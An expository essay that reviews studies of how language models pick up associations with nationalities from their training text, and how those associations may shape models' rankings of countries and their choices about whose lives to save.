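The United States and Japan have long been major donors of foreign aid, so "aid" may appear near their names as often as it does near "Pakistan". A collocation count would then make donors look as needy as recipients. To avoid this, a researcher has to record who acts on whom. Church and Hanks describe an early method, in which software analysed the grammar of 44 million words of news and extracted about four million combinations of subject, verb and object. The same method would separate sentences in which Pakistan receives help from those in which it sends help to Nepal.

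Negation causes a similar error. "Nigeria does not need aid" adds one to the count, just as "Nigeria needs aid" does. Quotations cause errors too. A columnist might repeat a politician's description of Nigeria as helpless in order to reject it, but the description would be counted as if the columnist agreed with it. Words with several meanings also add noise, such as "relief", which appears in articles about tax as well. A large model can use the surrounding words to tell these cases apart, but it doesn't always. The models that Zhang, Li and Wu trained on plain statements about invented countries largely ignored the word "not".

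A short window also misses most of a long article. A report might name Pakistan in its first sentence and then use "the country" and "the survivors" for twenty paragraphs. A language model can connect those paragraphs with Pakistan even though they fall outside a ten-word window. Widening the window to the whole document includes them, but it also includes everything written there about India or Afghanistan.

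*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) shows that broad word counts may be a misleading guide to a model's associations. ClinicalBERT is a small model trained on hospital notes. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, changed the patient's race and sex, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to words such as "refused". Of the 32 statistically significant differences, 21 were in the opposite direction from the word counts. For example, "refused" was about twice as common in notes on Black patients as in notes on white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability in sentences about Black women than in the same sentences about white men.

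The counts do not establish Soetan's conclusion that most of the bias comes from the model and not from its training data. They cover all the notes on each group of patients, whose race Soetan took from the hospital's database. A note can contain "refused" without mentioning race, and the model cannot learn to associate the two from such a note. Counting words near the descriptions of race would make the comparison more informative, but it is still a reason not to assume that a model's associations match the frequencies in its corpus.

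The corpus a researcher searches may differ from the text the model learned from. Developers usually remove duplicates, such as copies of news agency reports, and filter out pages they consider low in quality. They may also repeat sources they consider valuable, so an encyclopaedia article could appear once in a raw web archive and several times in training. Filters can also remove a larger share of pages from some countries than from others, for instance if they exclude many pages from Nigerian forums.

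Collocates are only a proxy for what a large model learns, and they are most useful for comparing countries that play similar roles in the text. "Aid" near "Pakistan" and "aid" near "Bangladesh" mostly refer to aid that the country receives, so a large difference in PMI probably reflects a difference in how people write about the two. The same difference between Pakistan and Japan would be much harder to interpret, because "aid" near "Japan" often refers to aid that Japan gives.

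## Evidence that models reproduce what text says about nations

Word counts can be misleading about a model's associations, as they were for ClinicalBERT, so better evidence comes from measuring the same nationalities in both the training text and the model trained on it. *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing* (Köksal, Yalcin and colleagues, 2023) did this for BERT, which was trained on English Wikipedia and a large collection of books.

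### How LABDet works

Their method, LABDet, measures how much a nationality changes the sentiment of an otherwise neutral sentence. BERT turns each sentence into lists of numbers rather than a sentiment score, so Köksal and colleagues trained a small classifier to label sentences positive or negative from those numbers. During training, they kept BERT frozen and adjusted only the classifier, which left what BERT had learned about nationalities unchanged.

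The classifier's training data consisted of more than 3,500 sentences, made by filling about ten templates, such as "This [noun] is making me feel [adjective]", with around 20 nouns and 25 adjectives. "This experience is making me feel happy" counts as positive, and the same sentence with "angry" counts as negative. None of the sentences mentions a nationality. Ordinary sentiment data would have spoiled the test, because restaurant reviews that complain about bad Mexican food could teach the classifier itself that "Mexican" is negative.

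They then gave the classifier sentences such as "This Syrian person is neutral", changing the nationality and using about 15 neutral adjectives. For comparison they used the same sentences with BERT's symbol for a hidden word where the nationality would be. The relative sentiment of nationality $c$ is the average of

$$d_c = s(\text{sentence with } c) - s(\text{sentence with the word hidden})$$

where $s$ is the classifier's positive score. The classifier never met a nationality in training, so a consistent difference most likely comes from the way BERT represents the word.

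To measure sentiment in the corpus, they collected every sentence in BERT's training text that contained one of 30 national, ethnic or regional terms. There were about 5,000 sentences for "Argentinian" and more than 1.5 million for "American". They hid the term in each sentence and had another language model, RoBERTa, score how positive the rest of the sentence was. A term's context positivity is the average of these scores. The table shows seven of the 30 terms.

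| Term | Context positivity in the corpus | Relative sentiment in BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Syrian | 0.55 | −0.20 |
| Turk | 0.57 | −0.48 |
| German | 0.63 | −0.21 |
| Pakistani | 0.65 | +0.09 |
| Nigerian | 0.68 | +0.24 |
| Brazilian | 0.72 | +0.40 |
| American | 0.72 | +0.08 |

Across all 30 terms, the correlation between the two columns is 0.59, so context positivity accounts for about 35 per cent of the variation in BERT's relative sentiment. With so few terms, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The terms also overlap, since "African" covers Nigerians and Ethiopians, who have their own entries.

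The result depends a good deal on "Turk" and "Brazilian", the terms with the lowest and highest relative sentiment. The correlation recalculated from the rounded figures is 0.60, but it falls to 0.48 without them. "Turk" is an odd choice beside adjectives like "German", since "This Turk person is neutral" is not normal English, and the awkwardness may explain part of its very low score.

The corpus scores differ from what one would expect from newspaper studies. Sentences about Nigerians were more positive than sentences about Germans or Japanese people. Köksal and colleagues attribute the lower German and Japanese scores to the Second World War, and the higher Nigerian score to the large number of Nigerians who write in English. Over 90 per cent of the sentences came from Wikipedia, so the result supports the suspicion that news is a poor guide to the overall tone of a training corpus. Nine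 of the eleven countries on GPT-4o's chart are among the 30 terms, so these scores can be compared with GPT-4o's choices about lives.

### Does the correlation show causation?

According to Köksal and colleagues, the correlation strongly suggests that pretraining data causes the model's bias. In one sense this is hardly in dispute, because BERT started from random numbers and learned from its corpus, so anything it associates with Syrians must come from that text.

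It is much less clear which property of the text is responsible. BERT could have learned from the tone of sentences containing "Syrian", from sentences about Damascus that never use the word, or from facts about the civil war, even when an encyclopaedia states them neutrally. Text about countries at war tends to have all three, so a correlation over 30 terms cannot separate their effects.

The ten most common nationality terms have an average relative sentiment of almost exactly zero in BERT, and so do the ten least common. This suggests that BERT does not simply favour familiar nationalities, since the most common terms should then have the highest relative sentiment.

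The scoring method is a more serious worry because RoBERTa is also a language model and learned from much of the same text as BERT. Even when "Syrian" is hidden, "Damascus" may still appear later in the sentence. If RoBERTa has a negative association with Syria, it may give such sentences lower scores, and part of the correlation would then be agreement between two similar models. Scoring the corpus with fixed word lists, as Bleich and colleagues did for newspapers, would avoid most of this problem.

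Köksal and colleagues also checked that LABDet gives stable results. The average correlation was 0.94 between scores from two types of classifier, and 0.83 between scores from the team's own templates and scores from other researchers' templates. These checks are good evidence that LABDet measures a real property of the models, but they don't show where that property came from.

In a Turkish-language model, "Turkish" raised the sentiment of a neutral sentence by 0.16 and "Greek" lowered it by 0.17. In a Dutch-language model, the word for a Turk lowered the sentiment by 0.40 and the word for a Greek raised it by 0.40. The facts about Greece are the same in both languages, so the difference probably comes from what Turkish and Dutch writers choose to say.

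However, they measured the training text only for English. For the other five languages, they relied on political history. They attribute the low scores of Syrians in several European models to prejudice against immigrants, and the high scores of Turks in the German model to how much a large, long-settled minority writes in German. Both explanations could be true, but without counts from the corpora, this kind of reasoning can fit almost any result.

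### Watching the association form

If a model learns its associations from the corpus, they should be absent before training and appear during it. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested this in two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a stereotype, such as one that describes Italy as full of "lazy" people and one that says "diligent" instead. From a sample of each model's training text, they calculated the PMI of "Italy" with each word, counting words up to 40 places apart. They tested whether the models preferred the sentence with the stronger association in the corpus, after allowing for word frequency and sentence length.

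There was no such correlation before training. It was consistently positive from the 2,000th training step onwards, and in OLMo 2 it persisted through post-training. It also held for most of the types of stereotype tested, which included gender, religion, age and nationality. The timing is strong evidence that the models learned the preferences from the text, although "lazy" may stand in for other things that people write about Italy.

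On the 216 pairs about nationality, OLMo 2 1B chose the stereotyped sentence only about half the time for most of its training, so a correlation like this does not mean that a model favours stereotypes overall. Some national biases may also form later. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports that post-training introduces the biases models show when they judge whose military action was justified.

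Employment figures can help show whether a model reproduces its training text or the facts behind it. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) counted male and female words near 220 occupations in the corpus used to train OLMo 7B. Women appeared less often than American employment figures would predict, and only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The model's text about these occupations followed the corpus closely and under-represented women slightly more. A model that had learned who does which job should have come closer to the employment figures.

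This kind of result would best support the hypothesis about nations, because it shows a model departing from reality in the same direction as its training text. But employment figures provide a measure of reality for occupations, and there is no such measure of how favourably people ought to write about Syria.

### Earlier results

Before LABDet, researchers mostly measured models but not their training text. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its model Gopher, describes a test in which the model continued sentences about ten countries, such as "People from Syria are". The sentiment of the continuations split the countries into two groups, and every Middle Eastern country was in the group with lower sentiment. The model used verbs such as "flee", "escape" and "help" more often about Syria than about Iceland, and verbs such as "visit", "see" and "eat" more often about Iceland.

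The report plausibly describes the words about Syria as reflecting recent events, but its counts cover only Gopher's output. The list is still useful because it includes "flee" and "help", the kind of words the need explanation requires.

In *Nationality Bias in Text Generation* (2023), Venkit, Gautam and colleagues had GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, write 100 stories for each of 193 nationalities. Each story began with words like "The French people are". They report that the sentiment of the stories correlated with a country's income group (0.935) and its number of internet users (0.818).

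These almost perfect correlations seem to describe groups of countries rather than individual ones. Average sentiment was 0.254 for high-income countries, 0.178 and 0.183 for the two middle-income groups, and 0.089 for low-income countries. Correlating these four averages with the groups' income rank gives 0.936. The same calculation for internet use gives 0.82 if countries without data count as the lowest group. Averaging removes most of the differences between countries, so a correlation across all 193 countries would almost certainly be weaker.

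Venkit and colleagues also compared the stories with 50 news articles for each nationality and concluded that GPT-2 exaggerates negative views. Articles about South Sudan scored 0.169, slightly above the 0.102 for the United Kingdom, while GPT-2's stories scored −0.728 for South Sudan and 0.287 for the United Kingdom. But GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, not from the archive that supplied the news articles, and those web pages may have been much more negative about South Sudan.

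GPT-2 and BERT's results also differ for poorer countries. GPT-2's stories were less favourable to them on average, whereas BERT scored Nigerians and Indians well above Germans. This could be because the two studies measured sentiment differently, but the training text could also easily have led to different associations, since GPT-2 was trained on web pages selected by Reddit users and BERT on an encyclopaedia.

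Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, examined classifiers that companies use to sort tweets. They replaced people's names in 8,891 English tweets with common names from various countries, leaving any country names unchanged. With Moroccan names, the emotion classifier labelled 60 per cent more tweets as angry. The hate-speech classifier labelled 23.5 per cent more tweets as hateful with British names, but only 2 per cent more with Moroccan ones.

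A foreign name therefore did not always make the output less favourable. Sentiment scores tended to be more positive for names that were more predictable to the underlying model, though the correlation was only about 0.14. This suggests that familiarity with a name has an influence separate from that of what people write about the country.

### Twenty million comparisons between places

*The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026), which Trhlik and colleagues partly repeated, is the largest test of how ChatGPT ranks places by their traits. Between March and May 2025, Kerche, Zook and Graham sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper version of GPT-4o. They compared 197 countries, along with states, cities and neighbourhoods, on 311 qualities ranging from safety to bread.

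A typical question was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?", and the model was told to answer with one name only. Each pair appeared in both orders. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose the other country both times. If the two answers conflicted, neither country's score changed. With 197 countries, testing one quality required 38,612 questions, and scores could run from −196 to 196.

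The model's answers about which country has smarter people placed every high-income country in the top category, along with China, India and several other emerging economies. They placed most African countries in the lowest category, and Chad ranked last. For beauty, Kerche and colleagues report results for neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro, where the model favoured areas with more white or affluent residents.

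Rich countries did not come first on every question. Iran came first for poetry traditions and Costa Rica for "vibes", while Brazil and Nigeria ranked high for music. About 16 per cent of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal, most often when the question was insulting, such as which country's people are uglier or more stupid. Kerche and colleagues suspect that post-training taught the model to avoid such questions.

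The audit examined the model's answers but no training text, so it does not establish why the model gave those answers. Kerche and colleagues sort the rankings into five types of bias and propose a cause for each.

| Type of bias | Proposed cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Little accessible text about a place, especially in English | Much of Africa ranks low for "artsy" people |
| Pattern | Frequent pairings of words | Rich countries rank high for smart people |
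| Averaging | Many sources reduced to one dominant theme | Iran ranks first for poetry |
| Trope | Familiar stereotypes | Costa Rica ranks first for "vibes" |
| Proxy | Measurable substitutes for vague qualities | Countries with many start-ups rank high for entrepreneurial spirit |

Pattern bias is the closest to the collocation hypothesis. Kerche and colleagues suggest that the model ranks some countries as smarter because phrases like "smart Finns" are common online, but did not count such phrases. A model that had learned about school enrolment or national income could produce a similar ranking. The researchers describe their discussion as interpretive and leave comparisons with other statistics to future work.

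The five types also overlap so much that it is hard to see what result would count against them. Western Sahara ranks last for musicians, supposedly because little text covers its music. Nigeria ranks high, supposedly because a few famous artists dominate patchy coverage. Thin coverage can explain either a low rank or a high one. The typology is a useful list of possible causes, but researchers would need to measure each cause in a corpus before using it to explain a particular ranking.

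Another audit makes factual knowledge a less likely explanation for at least some of the preference for rich countries. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, gave 16 models sentences that contain enough information to settle the answer. If a sentence says that a country's funding claims collapsed when partners asked for proof, the country is not credible, whether it is Sweden or Algeria. Changing only the name still shifted the models' answers, though it should have made no difference, and the shift generally favoured Western and wealthier countries. It was larger in bigger models and smaller after post-training on instructions.

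### Better at traits, last to be saved

GPT-4o-mini places the United States in the top category for having smart people and Nigeria no higher than the middle. When GPT-4o chooses whom to save, Nigeria comes first of eleven countries and the United States last. If both results reflected a general preference for some countries over others, the two orders should roughly agree.

Both studies forced a choice and asked each question in both orders, so the question format does not explain the reversal. The studies used different models, but when Kerche and colleagues compared the two on which countries are more LGBTQ+ friendly, the models' choices differed only 3 per cent of the time. That comparison covered only one question, so the models could still disagree about intelligence or saving lives. The contrast also applies mainly to OpenAI's models, because Trhlik and colleagues found that the lean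 towards rich countries varies with the model and the writing task.

"Smarter" also measures more than liking. A model could rank Chad last because it has learned that few children there finish school, without any hostility to Chadians. But this further weakens the sentiment explanation, because a favourable description of a country's people evidently does not lead GPT-4o to save them first.

The same association could explain both results, which a single scale of liking cannot. If a model links Nigeria with poverty and crisis, that link could lower Nigeria's rank on questions about intelligence and raise it on questions about rescue. Gopher's output about Syria had low sentiment and included the words "flee" and "help". A model with those associations could describe Syria unfavourably and still choose to save a Syrian.

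## How an association could decide a moral choice

Something has to connect the words that a country's name brings up, such as "flee" and "help" for Syria, to the model's choice of "A" or "B". The sentiment and need explanations differ on what makes that connection.

### Two routes to an answer

Suppose option A saves 10 people in Haiti and option B saves 10 people in Singapore. As the model processes each name, words that often appear near that name become more likely in its predictions, even though the question contains none of them. The sentiment explanation then continues as follows.

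1. Text about Singapore is more favourable than text about Haiti, so the name "Singapore" leans towards favourable words.
2. The tone spreads from the name to the whole option, much as a nationality changed the sentiment of neutral sentences in BERT.
3. The question asks which outcome the model prefers, and the option with the more favourable tone gets the higher probability. The model answers "B".

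The need explanation starts from other words and ends with the other letter.

1. Text about Haiti is full of earthquakes, victims and relief, so the name "Haiti" leans towards those words.
2. The option says that people are saved. Together with the name, this resembles many reports in which outsiders rescue Haitians and the writer treats the rescue as urgent and good.
3. That option gets the higher probability, and the model answers "A".

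Both routes are weakest at the second step. Praise for Singapore's schools and airport gives no obvious reason to save Singaporeans first. A link between "Haiti" and "rescue" may make a sentence about rescuing Haitians more predictable without making it seem better to rescue them than to rescue Singaporeans.

A simple formula covers both routes:

$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,(s_A - s_B) + \gamma \ln \frac{N_A}{N_B}$$

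Here $s$ is the strength of the relevant association for each country, $\beta$ is how much it affects the answer, $N$ is the number of people saved and $\gamma$ is how strongly the model responds to that number. In the sentiment explanation $s$ measures favourable text, and in the need explanation it measures text about danger and rescue. The model is equally likely to choose either country when both sides of the equation are zero, which gives an exchange rate of $e^{\beta(s_A - s_B)/\gamma}$ lives in country B for each life in country A. If the association alone would make the model choose A 73 per cent of the time, and $\gamma$ is 0.45, the rate is about nine to one.

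### Predictions for six countries

The last two columns are predictions of how highly a model will value lives in each country. These predictions depend on the assumed picture in the second column, which nobody has measured for all six countries in one corpus.

| Country | Assumed picture in the text | Sentiment explanation predicts | Need explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti | Earthquakes, gangs, relief | Low | Very high |
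| Ukraine | Invasion, refugees, sympathy | Low if war words count as unfavourable, high if sympathy counts more | High |
| Pakistan | Terrorism, floods, appeals | Low | High |
| Nigeria | Violence and corruption in news, a wider range elsewhere | Low from news, fairly high from Wikipedia | Middle to high |
| Singapore | Wealth, order, trade | High | Very low |
| United States | Politics, business, entertainment | Middle to high | Low |

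GPT-4o's chart includes three of these countries. Pakistan's place near the top and the United States' place at the bottom fit the need column better. Nigeria's first place fits it less well, because the studies of news about Nigeria found far more coverage of violence than of aid. Haiti, Ukraine and Singapore are not on the chart, so they are better tests.

*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) tested need against reputation directly by having five models play a professor who could give a paywalled article, a dataset or a CV to only one of two people. One person came from the Global North and the other from the Global South, and the experiment covered all 2,560 pairings of 32 northern and 80 southern countries. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the Global South. They strongly preferred people from low-income countries, but had little or no preference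 for the Global South when the two countries had equal incomes. Two small models, Gemma 3n E2B and Llama 3.1 8B, favoured the Global North regardless of the countries' incomes.

In a pilot where the professor received one request at a time, every model approved every request. The preferences appeared only when the models had to turn someone down, as with GPT-4o's choices about lives.

The large models therefore behave roughly as the need explanation predicts, and the small ones as the sentiment explanation does. But "need" here means national income, which a model can recall as a fact. The large models also differ from the small ones in their training data and post-training, so AlDahoul and colleagues draw no conclusion about what causes the split.

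### Naming a place in front of a satellite image

The experiment closest to the proposed mechanism concerns disaster damage. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models that accept images as well as text. They used 240 pairs of satellite and other aerial images from 43 disasters. Each pair shows an area before the disaster, with every building intact, and afterwards, with damaged buildings. The models had to say whether an image showed buildings damaged or destroyed by a disaster.

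The versions differed in only one sentence. It might say that the image showed the port of Beirut, without mentioning the 2020 explosion there. Other versions named a control place without well-known disasters, such as Marseille, or omitted the sentence.

| Sentence before the question | False alarms on intact buildings | Detection of real damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| Place shown | 12.6% | 72.7% |
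| Place shown and date of the disaster | 21.6% | about 77% |
| Control place | 2.5% | 54.5% |

Twenty-four of the 27 models gave more false alarms when the sentence named the place shown. The largest increase, 28.6 percentage points, was for southwestern Haiti, which had an earthquake in 2021. The name made the models report damage more often for both damaged and intact buildings, and did not help them tell the two apart. Naming a control place made them report damage less often.

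The effect also appeared in simulated rescue decisions. In one task, a model had a single search-and-rescue team to send to either an intact site or a damaged one. Chen and colleagues gave one site a disaster-linked name and the other a control name. The model sent the team to the intact site 10.6 points more often when that site had the disaster-linked name than when the damaged site had it. In another task, models considered one site at a time and sent a team to intact sites 7.8 points more often when those sites had the disaster-linked name.

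This is good evidence that what a model has learned from text can change who gets help, and the direction fits the need explanation. It is weaker evidence about moral valuation, because the models may have sent the team to the wrong site due to a factual mistake, namely that people there were in danger. The questions about lives leave less room for such a mistake, because the prompt gives the number of people each option saves.

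Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of ten of the models whose weights are public. The classifiers separated damaged areas from intact ones equally well whether or not the models were given the place and date. So the models still had the visual information, and the place name affected how they used it.

To find out where this happened, they blocked later parts of the prompt from using the place and date. Blocking only the final position, where the model produces its answer, made almost no difference. Also blocking the words of the question cut false alarms from 32.8 to 11.3 per cent, slightly below the 13.6 per cent without any place name. The name affects the answer while the model processes the question, mostly in the middle layers.

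The place and date raised the model's probability of answering "yes" on 80.5 per cent of the images of intact areas, but changed the answer from "no" to "yes" on only 22.0 per cent. So an association can shift a model's probabilities without changing its answer. Something similar could explain why GPT-4o always chose "no preference" when that option was available, but still ranked countries when it wasn't.

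### Remembered events or loose associations?

Most of the results suggest that the models were recalling particular disasters. Chen and colleagues scored ten models on their knowledge of each disaster, using text alone. Across the 43 disasters, the increase in false alarms had a correlation of 0.55 with that score, but only 0.24 with the number of mentions in web text and 0.26 with the death toll.

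The false alarms also depended on the date. Models that had learned when each disaster happened gave no extra false alarms for dates before it. Their false alarms jumped at the date of the disaster and declined over the next two years, as if the place were being rebuilt. A loose link between "Beirut" and "explosion" would affect July and September 2020 alike, even though the explosion happened in August.

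For recent disasters that the open-weight models did not recognise, adding a sentence naming the place and date did not raise the false alarm rate, which was 5.9 per cent without the sentence and 3.6 per cent with it. Attaching the places and dates of five famous disasters to the same images raised the rate to 23.7 per cent.

Still, the gap between 0.55 and 0.24 does not fully separate knowledge from association. One of the three parts of the knowledge score measures how strongly a model links a description of the disaster to the right place name, which is itself a kind of association. The web mentions were counted in a public corpus, used as a proxy for the models' own training text, and using a proxy probably weakened the correlation for mentions. In the OLMo 2 models, disasters mentioned more often in the models' own training text had higher knowledge scores, with correlations of 0.57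 and 0.59. Repetition may therefore matter mainly because it helps a model learn about the event.

Several open-weight models that were less accurate with dates gave more false alarms exactly twelve months before and after a disaster. They seem to have loosely associated the place with the month and ignored the year.

The effect also depended on the language of the prompt. In English and five other languages with large Wikipedia editions, the place and date increased false alarms by 10.6 points on average. In Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic, whose editions are small, the increase was 2.1 points. This difference is consistent with the idea that models learn about disasters from text in each language, but it could also arise because they understand Hausa and Yoruba less well.

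### When the prompt names only a country

Naming only the country raised false alarms by less than 2 points on average, compared with 6.5 for naming the specific place and 14.2 for naming the disaster. This seems to count against the hypothesis, since the exchange-rate questions name nothing more specific than a country.

However, that average compares prompts that name a country with prompts that name none, and 19 of the 43 disasters happened in the United States. The questions about lives compare one country with another, and a separate test by Chen and colleagues comes closer to this. They showed models images of ordinary residential areas without visible damage and changed the country in the prompt. In the open-weight models, naming a country without a recent major war, such as Canada or Poland, cut reports of damage from 12.8 to 3.3 per cent. Naming a conflict-affected country, such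 as Syria or Somalia, raised them to 15.0 per cent. The gap between the two groups was almost 12 percentage points, mostly because reports of damage fell when the prompt named a country without a recent major war. In the proprietary models, the gap was only 3.3 points.

A country's name can therefore have a substantial effect, at least in some models. The test does not isolate the effect of wording, because the peaceful countries were also much richer than most of the conflict-affected ones, and every model could have learned which countries had been at war.

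Comparing Ukraine with Nigeria may help to separate the effect of the amount of text about danger from the effect of facts about deaths or income. Chen and colleagues counted phrases such as "war in Ukraine" and "Ukraine conflict" in Dolma, an open training corpus, and found about 1.2 million for Ukraine and 10,800 for Nigeria. Ukraine had about 34 times as many of these phrases as Nigeria for each person killed in organised violence since 1989. If the amount of text about danger decides a model's choices, the model should favour Ukrainians over Nigerians by more than the facts about deaths or income would justify. The count probably understates text about Nigeria's conflicts, since writers often refer to them by the name of the armed group Boko Haram.

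Giving a model the facts may not be enough to correct for uneven coverage. Even when Chen and colleagues told the models the true share of damaged buildings in each image, including the place and date raised false alarms by 6.6 points. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that adding counts of violent events to the prompt made models' predictions worse for conflicts that receive little coverage.

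### Suffering and blame

Under the need explanation, all suffering is a reason to help, but models also respond to who is to blame for it. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, gave 14 models requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, based on crowdfunding appeals. The requests came in five versions. In the rent appeals, for example, one person has lost a job after months of weak sales, another has quit hoping to find something better, and a third has been fired for missing shifts because of drinking. A fourth was fired for the same reason but has started treatment. The last version gives no cause.

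When the models divided $10,000 among several people, they gave an average of $469 more to people whose problem had an external cause than to people whose own choice had caused it. People in the second group received $691 more than people whose problem had a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Saying that a person was making amends added another $795. Lukk used names to signal race and gender, and the differences between racial groups and between men and women were much smaller.

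For countries, this suggests a more exact version of the need explanation. Text that attributes a country's suffering to an earthquake should raise the value a model places on its people's lives more than text that attributes it to their own choices. The value placed on Pakistani lives would then rise with reports on floods and fall with reports that present Pakistanis as accomplices of terrorists, even if both kinds of report describe people in danger. Framing, including who caused a problem, would matter more than the number of words about victims.

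Applying these results to countries requires a large inference, because the models could read the cause of need in the prompt, whereas the hypothesis requires them to supply it from pretraining. The dollar amounts also depended on wording. In a subset of the tests, the typical gap between external and self-inflicted causes rose from $165 to $280 when the prompt mentioned who would benefit most, and to $381 when it mentioned who was most deserving. Lukk did not have people divide the same money, so it is unclear whether the models respond to blame more strongly than people do.

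Another of Lukk's results bears on GPT-4o's ranking. When appeals were identical except for names signalling different races, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the appeals also told different stories, equal splits almost disappeared, and the average racial gap grew from $36 to $121. Some models gave tied ranks even when the instructions required them to put people in order. The models may have recognised a test of bias or learned to treat such comparisons equally, or equal treatment may have been the sensible answer to identical appeals. The results do not show which explanation is right.

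### Priorities and public debate

If models pick up priorities from the amount of public discussion, the effect should also appear in questions that aren't about countries. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among twelve areas. Each model did this six times for Spain and six times for Germany, producing 48 budgets in total.

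| Area | Average share in the models' budgets | Approximate real share in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% in Spain, 14.1% in Germany | 40–45% |
| Housing | about 8.7% | about 2% |
| Employment | about 11.2% | about 5.5% |

They conclude that the models reflect public debate, in which the housing crisis and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. But they did not measure the debate in any corpus. They had also predicted that the models would give housing too little, and they offered this explanation after finding the opposite.

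The format of the task explains much of the pattern without reference to public debate. The prompt divided the twelve areas into 72 smaller categories, seven of them for housing, seven for employment and five for pensions. A model that spread the money evenly over the categories would give housing and employment 9.7 per cent each and pensions 6.9 per cent. GPT-4o gave pensions about 8 per cent in both countries, which is close to an even split. The prompts also mentioned housing problems in both countries and high youth unemployment in Spain, so the models did not need information about these from training.

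Claude allocated 25.6 per cent of the Spanish budget to pensions, more than three times GPT-4o's share. Public debate alone is unlikely to explain this difference, because the models share much of their training text. The study shows how easily a plausible explanation based on public debate can fit a model's priorities when nobody has measured how much each topic is discussed.

### Why reasoning might shrink the preference

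GPT-4o's exchange rates reportedly move much closer to 1 when it reasons in writing before answering. The association hypothesis would explain this by what the model can draw on, which is only the question and its associations with the names if it answers immediately. Writing first gives it other considerations to use, which may include that every life counts equally or that 100 people are more than 10, and these compete with the association without removing it.

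The satellite experiment gives this some support. Asking the models to list visible damage before answering reduced the effect of the place and date from 14.5 to 9.5 points. Having them criticise and revise their answers reduced it to 6.3, although they also missed more real damage. Telling them to answer carefully did not help.

Apsel and Jones (2026) complicate this account in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked models to match words such as "career" and "family" with names such as Ben and Julia. A score of 1 means every match follows the stereotype, and 0 means the matches don't lean either way. Across fifteen stereotypes, reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which answers without reasoning. Reasoning made no significant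 difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B.

They then tested neutral words that pick up a good or bad tone from the words they often appear with, as "cause" does from "damage" and "illness". Reasoning did not produce a similar reduction for these words. If reasoning generally weakened associations from text, it should have weakened these too. A better explanation may be that some models have learned in post-training to avoid social stereotypes, and apply that rule more consistently when they reason.

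This kind of rule would shrink the gap in how a model values Nigerian and American lives, whether the gap came from the model's knowledge that Nigeria is poor or from an association with rescue.

Reasoning could also lower the exchange rate just by making a model give more weight to the numbers. In the invented example above, raising $\gamma$ from 0.45 to 1.5 lowers the rate from about nine to about two, even though the association is unchanged. To rule this out, researchers would need to report how often a model favours each country when the numbers are equal, with and without reasoning.

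The smaller rates are therefore consistent with an association but are weak evidence for one. They fit less well with the explanation that the model repeats written arguments for helping the poor, because reasoning would let it set out those arguments, and the gap might then stay the same or grow.

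## Other explanations: written moral arguments and later training

A model can also learn whom to help from explicit moral arguments. Philosophers, charity evaluators and effective altruists (people who try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good) have published many arguments for helping people in poor countries. The philosopher Peter Singer made the best-known one in the early 1970s, when refugees were fleeing East Bengal, now Bangladesh. He argued that people who can prevent something very bad with little sacrifice ought to do it, and that distance makes no moral difference. Charity evaluators such as GiveWell add cost estimates, which usually show that a donation saves more lives in a poor country than in a rich one.

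The moral-argument explanation is that models repeat this conclusion when they have to choose whom to save.

### From charity advice to choices about lives

Models do repeat such arguments when they give advice. In May 2026 a writer sympathetic to effective altruism asked two questions of seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some models were tested at several settings, which produced ten sets of answers. The first question was where the model would donate if it had money to give away. Global health came first in eight of the ten answers. In five, the model applied effective altruist principles unprompted, in two more it cited a related framework or organisation with approval, and in three it did neither.

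Answers to the second question, about the morally best jobs, drew even more on the ideas of effective altruism, but those ideas led to different priorities. Seven answers put work on catastrophic risks from AI first or second, and five left out global health altogether. A model can therefore follow effective altruists closely without favouring poor countries.

Claude's answers were no more typical of effective altruism than ChatGPT's or Gemini's, so the author doubted that any developer had put the ideas there on purpose. One commenter's simpler explanation was that few people write about where to give without already having a cause in mind, and effective altruists may write much of the text by those who do. The models could just be giving the most common answer, which is how they work under the moral-argument explanation.

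The author later added a note that the results depended on the wording more than expected. The author's mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities, asked the free versions of three chatbots a similar question in her own words. Claude still applied effective altruist principles, ChatGPT only cited something related, and Gemini did neither. Another commenter told Gemini about taking a son to hospital and wanting to do more for other parents, and its reply contained nothing like effective altruism. But Claude and ChatGPT both suggested some high-impact global giving even when the question was about Jewish charitable obligations.

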